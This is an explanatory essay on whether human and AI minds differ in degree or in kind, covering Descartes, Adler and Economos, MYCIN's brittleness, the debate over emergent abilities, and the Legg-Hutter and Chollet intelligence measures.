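# Do human and machine minds differ in degree or in kind? Versatility, emergencies and brittleness

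## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether human minds and AI systems differ in degree or in kind. They differ in degree if both have an ability that comes in degrees, such as the ability to learn from experience, and one has more of it. They differ in kind if one has something that the other lacks altogether. René Descartes argued for a difference in kind in 1637, with two tests for telling a machine from a person. Three comparisons bear on the dispute today: how many kinds of task humans and AI systems can take on, how they act in an emergency, and how they fail when conditions change.

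The answer matters because for years developers improved AI mostly by building larger systems and training them on more data with more computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, the gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the first round, and from extra computing while a system works on its answer. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure. If people and machines differ in degree, more data and computing may close the gap. If they differ in kind, more of the same may never close it, and somebody will have to invent a different design. Neither outcome is certain, because a gap of degree can cost too much to close, and what looks like a difference in kind can turn out to be one of degree.

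Kriuk (2026), in the independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, describes the hopeful view as an extrapolation that because larger models gained abilities that surprised their designers, still larger ones will gain the rest. Kriuk rejects this conclusion, arguing that scale has greatly widened the range of tasks one model covers but has done less for adaptation without human help, since people still choose the prompts and the training settings. Kriuk also argues that scale has done almost nothing to help models change their structure, so a huge neural network remains one even when a simpler method would suit the problem better. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a person can use a calculator for long division without changing the structure of her mind, and many AI systems can now run other programs in much the same way.

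### Four sorts of AI system

An expert system is a program that holds specialists' knowledge of one field, usually as rules of the form "if these facts hold, do this". Programmers interview the specialists and write the rules down. When the program makes a mistake, the specialists correct it and the programmers add another rule.

A neural network gets its abilities from examples. It consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. During training, a procedure feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a network for recognizing pictures, the first layers may come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, though nobody has written a rule for what a face is.

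A language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many models also accept images. An AI agent is a system that can act with limited human oversight. Most current agents have a language model at the center. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a search, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This loop repeats until the task ends.

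### Narrow and general systems

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use it as a prime example of a narrow system, one that people build or train for a single task or a small family of tasks. Their other examples include the software of self-driving cars. They point out that such a car cannot make a legal chess move when a chessboard is held up to its camera, and that even the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

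Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many different goals in many different environments. It comes in degrees, since even the simplest goal-seeking system succeeds in some environments and no finite system succeeds in all of them. People, for example, do badly at the bottom of the sea and cannot work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. General intelligence also has very many dimensions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way of weighing, say, grasping with five fingers against solving verbal puzzles. Any single score therefore depends on a choice of weights, and different weights could produce a different ranking.

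The AI business ranks models on one scale, although which model is more capable depends on what the buyer wants done. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, a language model from the company Anthropic, passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. But TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the Google model scored higher on AutomationBench, one of the tests in Anthropic's own table, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

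This argument slightly blurs the distinction between narrow and general intelligence but doesn't eliminate it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. But they deny that every mind has a place on a single scale, with narrow programs at the bottom and people partway up.

### Training distribution and distribution shift

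Suppose an office trains a spam filter on its own mail. One message in a hundred mentions a prescription, and nearly all of those are junk from bogus pharmacies. The filter's training distribution is the range of messages in that mail and how often each kind appears. The filter learns to treat the word "prescription" as strong evidence of junk, which is correct for that distribution.

Now a real pharmacy installs the same filter. Half of its mail mentions prescriptions, nearly all of it genuine, and the filter throws away the customers' orders. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it now gets. Telling junk from real mail is no harder at the pharmacy than it was at the office, and a new clerk would learn to do it in a morning. A system is brittle if its performance drops steeply after a change that leaves the task feasible. If performance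 declines gradually as conditions worsen, engineers call it graceful degradation.

An expert system has no training distribution in this sense, because it does not learn from a sample of cases. The rough equivalent is the set of situations its authors thought of when writing the rules.

### The complaint of the 1980s

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He called expert systems brittle, meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers first had in mind and usually did not recognize their own limitations.

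McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. The doctor answered questions about the patient's age and sex, the suspected bacteria, the symptoms and the laboratory results, and MYCIN then recommended a course of antibiotics. Each of its rules had a pattern and an action. If the pattern matched the facts in its database, the program carried out the action. Otherwise, it tried another rule. McCarthy reports that, within its field, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases when the experts had to work in the same way.

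If a doctor enters into MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then because nobody had treated the diarrhea.

MYCIN failed here because of what it could represent. It had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. Strictly, it had none for patients either, since it collected facts about the patient at hand but never compared one patient with another. A programmer could have fixed the cholera case by adding a rule that prescribed fluids, but MYCIN would still have lacked the general fact behind that rule, that a treatment has to work before the patient dies, because it had no terms for expressing it.

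MYCIN flagged some gaps in its knowledge. When a doctor entered a bacterium missing from its lists, the program displayed "unrecognized response". One such bacterium was the cause of Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. The dangerous cases were those that matched a rule but required knowledge the rules did not contain.

This is only one demonstration, and McCarthy had been arguing for common sense in programs since 1958, but he did not overstate it. He wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some, and that a physician would presumably see that the diarrhea needed treatment. The specialists he consulted disagreed on whether doctors should have the program at all. Some would have allowed it if someone kept its database current, while others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because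 it did not detect when it had reached its limits.

The researcher Douglas Lenat treated brittleness as a lack of knowledge that engineers could supply. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed to spend a decade building a giant store of everyday knowledge, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia to print, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. They theorized that people faced with a surprise fall back on more general knowledge when their expert knowledge runs out and, if that fails, draw an analogy from a distant field. A doctor who is stuck, for example, might think of the disease as an enemy force and ask how to contain it.

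Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, used this idea to describe how systems fail. An expert system moves along a high plateau of competence until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, then drops off a cliff. People have a much broader plateau and a gentler fall, because they have layers of weaker, more general knowledge underneath. An engineer with a faulty circuit of an unfamiliar make can still apply general electronics, look up the components in a handbook, or switch the circuit off and on. A program for diagnosing skin diseases has no such general knowledge, and might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

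In their second example, someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a factory milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still take large parts but not small ones, which might fall through, even if they had never imagined such an accident. A typical scheduling program would describe the machine at one fixed level of detail, with no way to represent the hole.

On this account people and programs differ in degree, specifically in how much they know. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules could bring a program to the level of an ordinary practitioner in many useful tasks, while everything that people commonly know might come to about a million entries. Writing in somewhat fewer than that would take two centuries of one person's labor, which a team could complete in about a decade for some $50 million. The program could then learn the rest by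 reading, and perhaps a decade later it would match people in breadth and depth. They said they were less confident in this timetable than in the diagnosis. They also held that crossing certain thresholds of knowledge "leads to a qualitative change", so in their view a difference in amount could produce what looks like a difference in kind.

McCarthy's reading of MYCIN points to a difficulty with this. A program that lacks the terms to express a fact needs a new way of representing the world, and a count of entries does not measure that. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to add new forms of representation whenever the old ones proved awkward. The question of degree or kind then arises again on a small scale, because such an addition could count as more of the same or as something new.

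### What learning changed

Lenat and Feigenbaum dismissed the alternative of relying on a larger neural net. They included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of things that researchers wished were true. Lenat and his co-authors made the same point more calmly in a 1985 article, writing that decades of work had convinced them that machine learning could not scale up without a large initial base of knowledge.

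Developers nonetheless now build general-purpose AI with big neural networks. The broad knowledge that Lenat wanted to type in by hand came instead from huge collections of text, images and other data. This counts against his method but hardly against his diagnosis, since systems with broader knowledge did become far more flexible.

As a result, the first half of McCarthy's complaint mostly no longer applies. A programmer had to write new rules and perhaps new variables to extend MYCIN, whereas a user can often extend a language model to a new task just by describing it. The second half has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists fabricated information among the continuing failures of AI systems, along with weaker performance in languages that are rare in the training data and trouble with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. It calls their abilities "jagged"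 because the same system can excel on a difficult test and fail at a basic task. Its evidence stops in December 2025 and newer models have appeared since, so the list is a guide to the kinds of failure but doesn't measure how common they are now.

Learning made the problem harder to see in one respect. McCarthy found the gap in MYCIN by listing its variables and noticing what was missing. Nobody can read a neural network's weights that way, and according to the report, the inner workings of current models are poorly understood. A network also has no built-in counterpart to "unrecognized response". Unless its developers add a check, it produces an output for any input in the right format, however little that input resembles the training data.

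A general-purpose model of late 2026 is not narrow in the way MYCIN and Deep Blue were. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a set of software engineering tasks, 89.3% on operating a computer and 74.2% on a broad examination of expert knowledge, TecAdmin reports. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, had the top score on a chip design test and scored 84.5% on 99 medicinal chemistry questions, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Developers chose and reported these tests themselves, so the exact scores deserve some suspicion. The range of subjects is harder to dismiss, because in the 1980s each would have needed a separate expert system, with its own rules and specialists to interview. The plainest reason for thinking a machine different in kind from a person used to be that it could do only one thing. That reason no longer holds for these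 models, so the question now has to be about how far their breadth extends and how they behave at its limits.

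## What makes a difference one of degree or of kind

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler developed a scheme for classifying differences of degree and kind in his book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). He wanted to know how people differ from other animals, and the book also discusses machines. Judith Economos criticized the scheme in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), a conference paper reproduced by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

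### Adler's scheme

Two airport runways differ in degree if one is longer than the other. A triangle and a circle differ in kind, because the triangle has angles and the circle has none. Both examples come from Adler's *Intellect* (2020 reprint), a later restatement of the scheme. In a lecture, *The continuity of nature, part 1* (1966), Adler said that something can always fall between two things that differ in degree, but nothing can fall between having a feature and totally lacking it.

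He then subdivided differences in kind. In the table, x and y are the two things, p(x) is the amount of some graded property in x, and Q is a property that a thing either has or lacks. The symbols are simplified from Economos's.

| Difference | In symbols | In words | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In degree | p(x) > p(y) > 0 | Both have the property, and x has more of it. | A long runway and a short one |
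| Apparent in kind | p(x) is far above p(y) > 0, and no z at hand has p(x) > p(z) > p(y), though one is possible | A large difference in degree looks like one in kind because the cases in between are missing. | Colors on either side of a black band in a rainbow |
| Superficial in kind | Q(x) and not Q(y), because p(x) ≥ t > p(y) for some threshold t | x has something that y lacks, and a threshold in an underlying difference in degree explains it. | Water and ice |
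| Radical in kind | Q(x) and not Q(y), and no p and t explain it | x has something that y lacks, and no such threshold explains it. | Human conceptual thought, in Adler's view |

Adler illustrated an apparent difference in kind with a color spectrum partly covered by black bands. The colors on either side of a band look like separate kinds, but removing the band reveals the continuous range of colors between them.

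Ice, water and vapor are his example of superficial differences. A person can walk on ice, swim in water and breathe in vapor, though the molecules are the same in all three. Warming ice from −10°C to −5°C makes its molecules move more but leaves it rigid. Warming it another ten degrees melts it, so it flows. The amount of molecular motion explains the new property. He calls such differences superficial because a difference of degree underneath explains them, though they can still be important.

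Adler's only candidate for a radical difference was conceptual thought, which he held that people have and animals lack. In *Man and machine, part 1* (1966), he set out what would decide whether this difference is superficial or radical. It is superficial if brain activity is enough to produce conceptual thought, and radical if the brain is necessary but something immaterial has to be added. He accepted a test that could prove him wrong. In a 1967 lecture with the same title as his book, he said that a machine able to converse as people do would show that matter can think, and that people therefore differ from animals only superficially.

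Adler admitted in *Intellect* that he could offer no safe example of a radical difference from the rest of nature, because someone would probably find a difference in degree underlying it. But his definition requires only that a threshold not explain the difference, not that anything be immaterial. Two machines could meet it if one had a mechanism that the other lacked and would not gain however much it was enlarged.

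One property is enough to make two things differ in kind, though finding more such properties makes the conclusion safer. They can still differ in degree in many other respects. People and language models could therefore differ in kind despite having many similarities, and those similarities would still be real. Anyone who asks whether two minds differ in kind has to say which property they mean.

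### Economos's objections

Economos pointed out that the scheme counts too many differences as radical. If any property counts, every individual differs radically from every other, since each has the property of being that individual and no threshold explains it. Every physical object also differs radically from every other by its position in space and time. By this standard, two copies of one program on two identical computers would be as different in kind as Adler thought people and apes were. Economos expected a suitable restriction on the relevant properties to solve the problem but did not supply one.

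Two conditions would settle most cases of whether a property makes a difference one of kind. Several things must be able to share the property, which excludes being this particular copy or standing on this particular spot. The property must also help explain what its owner can do in the matter under discussion. Economos remarked that a man with two whole arms differs in kind from a man with one. Many people have two arms, and having them matters for rowing, but it doesn't explain how well either man does arithmetic. For minds, the properties that meet both conditions are abilities and the mechanisms behind them, such as a memory that lasts until the next day.

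The underlying difference in degree also needs a restriction, because some series of small changes connects almost any two physical objects. A mechanic could turn a typewriter into a piano one part at a time. If every such series counted, no difference would be radical. So the underlying quantity should be something that both things already have, like molecular motion or the number of layers in a neural network, and having more of it should produce the new property.

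In the standard examples of a difference in kind, one thing necessarily lacks a property the other has, as an odd number could not be even. Economos noticed that Adler also applied the idea to things that merely happen to lack a property. The one-armed man, for instance, could have had two arms. Similarly, a machine's lack of some ability can be a real difference in kind without being permanent.

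Her other objection is harder to meet. A glass of water seems radically different from a single molecule because the water has a temperature and the molecule doesn't. But physicists don't define temperature for single molecules, so a molecule doesn't lack temperature in the way that a snake lacks legs. Economos therefore suspected that differences in kind, especially radical ones, might depend on the model, meaning the set of concepts people use to describe the things. She left the question open.

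Restricting the properties does not remove this dependence, but one can check for it by describing the same two things in another reasonable way and seeing whether the difference remains. AI researchers did roughly this, though not in Adler's terms, when they argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a program has to carry out a 50-step task, and a single mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability r⁵⁰.

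| Reliability per step | Average number of wrong steps | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

A manager who tries the 90% version 200 times will see it succeed about once. If she then tries the 99% version 200 times, she will see about 121 successes, and may well conclude that the new program can do something the old one couldn't. But the average number of correct steps has only risen from 45 to 49.5. The difference appears to be one of kind because she hasn't seen the versions in between, such as those at 95% and 98%. The success curve has no threshold, but the manager can impose one by refusing to use a program that fails more than half the time. The program then needs to get about 98.6% of its steps right.

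The gain per step looks small if one counts correct steps, which increase by a tenth, but large if one counts mistakes, which fall by nine tenths.

The formula also assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. A program that gets 10% of its steps wrong, but notices and fixes nine out of ten of those errors before moving on, ends up with 99% of its steps right and completes 61% of its tasks. It does so even though it initially makes errors just as often as the version that almost always failed.

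### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They took the general idea from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how changes in quantity can lead to changes in quality. Their claim is weaker than emergence in philosophy. Economos used "emergentism" for the belief in radical differences, whereas Wei and colleagues were describing abilities that appear when a model passes a certain size, which fits Adler's superficial sort of difference.

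One example from Wei and colleagues was simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and then did much better. Google's LaMDA did the same at 68 billion. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted either jump. Wei and colleagues added that an ability might appear in a smaller model with, for example, better training data.

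Another of their cases shows why a failure may not indicate a difference in kind. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what words mean in particular sentences, GPT-3 could not reliably beat guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers thought the design or the training objective might be at fault, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM beat guessing without that change of design when it was enlarged to 540 billion parameters.

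Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied with the arithmetic of the 50 steps. A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. If the right answer has L tokens and all of them must be correct, the model's score is roughly r to the power L, where r is its chance of getting one token right. As models grow, r can improve smoothly while the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that tokens are not independent, but the formula produced curves much like the published ones.

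"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability depend on how answers are scored, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Larger models seemed to gain the ability suddenly when only exact answers counted, but the improvement was smooth when the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Earlier tests had been too short to tell a very low score from zero.

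Next they examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model put the highest probability on the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues even made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

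Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they did not think the lack of partial credit explained everything, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too.

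They made a strong case that many of the jumps only looked like differences in kind. The strict score is still valid, though, because it measures what the user gets. Someone who needs a sum needs all of its digits, and four correct digits out of five can be worse than no answer. The lenient score is better for predicting what the next model will do.

Later work found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, rather than by their size. On two broad collections of exam questions, performance began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level. This threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, or with the Brier score, which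 averages the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to explaining how a change can be both gradual and sudden. The researchers trained hundreds of small networks to add, varying the random numbers from which training starts. The networks trained on examples with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40. At many sizes they fell into two separate groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success when the successful group became the larger one. Researchers usually train one network at each size, so they tend to see only the jump. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score.

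They found something similar in a real language model. They took a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, reset its last layers to random values in 80 ways, and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they had not relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format. Others scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing, or higher. A version three times as large scored about 25% or higher every time.

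So the chance that a network learns to add the longer numbers changes by degree, while a particular network either learns it or doesn't. There is also a threshold of the sort Adler describes. The smallest networks never learned to add the longer numbers, and success first appeared at three layers, where most networks still failed. The difference between a successful network and one too small to learn the task is superficial, because size explains it.

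Two networks of the same size are a harder case. One can do the longer sums and the other can't, only because their training started differently. Adler's scheme would count this chance difference as radical unless some other quantity had passed a threshold. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers a more concrete explanation, based on language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The models gained certain abilities abruptly, at random points in training, when they learned which parts of the preceding text to use for the task.

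These experiments used small models because training a large one hundreds of times would cost too much, so they show that such jumps are possible but not how often they happen in the largest systems. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the definition that started the dispute is based only on performance and ignores the mechanisms inside the models. If developers had built only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would not have counted as emergent.

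### Achieving, working and learning

Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks scored perfectly on sums of the lengths they had trained on. A test limited to those lengths would not have distinguished them from the deeper networks, which could also do longer sums, yet the two sorts of network must have worked in different ways. It is therefore worth asking separately what two minds achieve, how they do it and how they learn, because they can be alike in one of these respects and differ in another.

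The three need not change together either. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, a model's behavior and its internals can change at different times, and one more abruptly than the other.

Two programs each complete the 50-step task 61% of the time, one by rarely making mistakes and the other by repairing most of the mistakes it makes. Their results are the same, but they differ in kind in how they work, because only the second has a way of checking itself. A buyer who looked only at the completion rate would miss this difference until something disabled the check and the second program's rate fell back to 0.5%.

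The medical program MYCIN roughly matched the experts within its field, so its results there differed from theirs slightly or not at all. It differed in kind in how it worked, since it had no terms for death. It differed even more in how it learned, because another thousand rules would have made it more knowledgeable without causing it to start learning from its patients. This difference in learning is at least plausibly a radical difference in kind, and it involves nothing immaterial.

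Language models are harder to classify, particularly in how they learn. Wei and colleagues describe how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its input without any change to its weights. Once the examples are removed, the model keeps nothing from them. A person who learns a card game by watching a few hands will usually remember some of it the next day. This looks like a difference in kind, but software can save the examples and put them back into the input later, much as a forgetful person uses a notebook. Whether the model and its saved examples together still lack something that people have depends partly on what one counts as part of the system, which is Economos's problem of the model again.

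### The same dispute about animals

According to Adler's *Man and brute, part 1* (1966), Charles Darwin repeatedly claimed in *The Descent of Man* that people differ from other mammals only in degree. Adler explains that this agreed with Darwin's account of species, in which one species looks different in kind from its neighbors because the varieties between them died out. If all those varieties had survived, there would be no gaps between species. Adler says most psychologists who compared people with animals agreed with Darwin.

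Adler's best evidence against them concerned how animals learn. Experimenters had taught chimpanzees several hundred symbols. Children know more words, but that is a difference of degree. Adler thought it more important that the chimpanzees only learned symbols for things they had perceived, whereas a child can learn the word "kindergarten" from a description, before ever seeing one. He also noted that no older chimpanzee had taught its symbols to a younger one. He predicted that no chimpanzee would ever learn a word from a description, which is a bold claim to base on a few decades of experiments. He conceded that even if he was right, the difference might be superficial, because a larger and more complex brain might explain it.

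In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that people and animals both notice perceptible similarities, but that only people reason systematically about more abstract relations, such as the resemblance between a key for a lock and a password for an account. Some researchers who published replies defended the reasoning of particular animals, such as dolphins, and others thought that language had made the difference. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli described the gap between human and animal minds as a discontinuity in the degree to which animals come close to this kind of reasoning. Such a gap could fit either of two rows in Adler's table. It would be an apparent difference in kind if extinct human relatives filled in the cases between, and a superficial one if this reasoning began only when some quantity in the brain passed a threshold.

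## Versatility: how many kinds of task a mind can take on

A mind is versatile if it can reach its goals in many tasks and settings, including ones it first has to learn about. Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method*, treated this as the mark of a mind. He meant his two tests for machines that looked and moved like people.

One test was language. Descartes granted that a machine could utter words, and even cry out that it was hurt when somebody touched it in a certain place. But he thought it could never arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The other test was action. He thought a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would fail at others, and its failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts, which he called organs, and not from knowledge.

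His argument for the action test runs as follows:

1. Reason is a "universal instrument" that people can use on every occasion.
2. A machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action.
3. Life presents so many different occasions that no machine could, in practice, contain enough arrangements.
4. Therefore no machine could act in all of them as reason enables people to act.

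Descartes applied the same reasoning to animals. Some animals outdo people at one activity but show no skill at others. He took this as evidence that they have no reason at all, since even a clock, which cannot reason, measures time better than people do.

### Where the argument fails

The claim that reason is universal is false if it means that people succeed at whatever they think about. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, gives the example of planning a route through a set of points on a map. People find nearly the shortest route when there are only a few points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. The claim is true if it only means that people can attempt any task, but the same is true of a program that attempts every task and botches half of them.

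The claim that each action needs its own arrangement of parts was roughly right for clocks, but it is wrong for pocket calculators. A calculator can add any of the 10¹⁶ pairs of whole numbers with up to eight digits using the same circuit, because one procedure covers every case. A new program can even change what a general-purpose computer does without changing its hardware.

Descartes was right that a machine could not have a separate arrangement for every remark it might have to answer. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words. Even if only one string in 10³⁰ makes sense, that leaves 10³⁰ remarks, far too many for a machine to store a reply to each. So a machine that can hold a conversation must have procedures that each cover many cases, rather than a list of replies to look up. Descartes thought only reason could supply such procedures.

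Descartes also concluded more than his argument supports. In John Veitch's translation, he calls it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough organs, an old expression meaning impossible for practical purposes. Yet he calls the tests "most certain", and soon afterwards says that the rational soul cannot come from matter and must be specially created. He reported arguing for this view of the soul in a treatise he had not published, so he may have had other grounds. But the tests alone support at most a practical limit, which moves as engineers learn to make parts smaller and fit more of them into a machine.

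### A machine that converses

Adler based his test on Descartes's language test. A machine passes if it can converse as people do. In *The Challenge to the Computer* (2004), a reprint of a chapter from his 1967 book, he wrote that a machine could pass even if it differed from people in many other ways. It would not need to work like a brain, just as an airplane can fly without working like a bird.

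Adler required the machine to start with no more than "infant programming", a few fixed connections like those a baby is born with, and then learn the language. He excluded computers that only follow a complete program, because their programmers determine everything they do. He had in mind the machine proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, who described a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to identify the machine.

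Adler also considered that people who believe in immaterial minds could defend their view by saying the talking machine had acquired an immaterial part of its own. He dismissed this as an appeal to ghosts or pixies, since the builders would have put in every component themselves and all of them would be material.

Language models come close to meeting his condition. Nobody writes rules for their replies, and they can't use English until they are trained. They can reply sensibly to remarks that nobody has made before. That is enough to pass the language test as Descartes worded it, because he asked only that a machine converse as well as the dullest person.

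One could object that language models don't learn as Adler wanted a machine to learn, from its own experience and from people teaching it as they teach a child. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. This large difference in learning doesn't support the view that matter cannot produce conversation, because a model is material however much text its training required.

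Descartes expected conversation and versatile action to go together, because he thought both came from reason, but machines can be good at one and poor at the other. A language model can explain how to load a dishwasher, but robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to a 2026 figure from Stanford's AI Index that Margondai and colleagues cite. Passing one of Descartes's tests is therefore weak evidence that a machine would pass the other, and measuring its versatility requires another method.

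### Adding up success across environments

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general measure. In Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the score of an agent, meaning any person, animal or program, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or other setting with rewards that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it is larger for more complicated environments. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and Σ means adding up the results for all environments.

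Each additional bit in an environment's description halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

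The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure. It collects nearly all the reward available in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compared it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one. The learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. They did not know how well a person would do, but suspected that the human brain might not score very high compared with some learning programs, since much of it is set up to process information from the human senses.

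Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. A program's length also depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor problem, since switching computers adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice of computer. But *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls that choice "highly nontrivial". A difference of twenty bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

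### How weights change the ranking

The same difficulty appears with only two tasks. Suppose mind A fixes software well but cooks poorly in an unfamiliar kitchen, while mind B cooks well and programs moderately well. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

| | Fixing software | Cooking | Total if software counts 80% and cooking 20% | Total if software counts 20% and cooking 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
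| Mind A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Mind B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Mind A scores higher under the first weighting and mind B under the second, though neither mind has changed. They tie when software gets five ninths of the total weight.

This difficulty underlies Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against ranking all minds on a single scale. They also deny that a good score on an intelligence test would settle the matter. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but those tests were meant only to indicate wider abilities in people, and a high score may not indicate the same abilities in a machine.

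Their argument is strongest when each mind is clearly better at something important, and weaker in lopsided cases. If A beats B at every task, no choice of weights can put B ahead. Suppose instead that Deep Blue scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else, while a person scores 0.1 at chess and 0.5 at everything else. Deep Blue then gets the higher total only if chess has more than about 36% of the weight, which would be hard to defend in a measure of general ability. So it makes sense to call a person more versatile than Deep Blue, even if there is no good way to rank a person against a modern language model.

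### Counting the cost of learning

Chollet's complaint about most AI tests is that developers can buy a high score. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, they can make a system very good at almost any task without making it better at handling new ones. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a chosen set of tasks, his formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

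| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| ω | How much value the evaluator places on the task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving it |
| C | A course of training that brings the system to that level |
| p(C) | The probability of that course of training |
| GD | Generalization difficulty: the share of the solution still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that fits the training cases |
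| P | Priors: how much of the solution was in the system from the start |
| E | Experience: how much relevant new information the system received while learning |

The Σ adds up the results for every course of training that works. A system does well if it starts with little relevant knowledge and, with little practice, reaches the required skill on tasks that differ a lot from its training.

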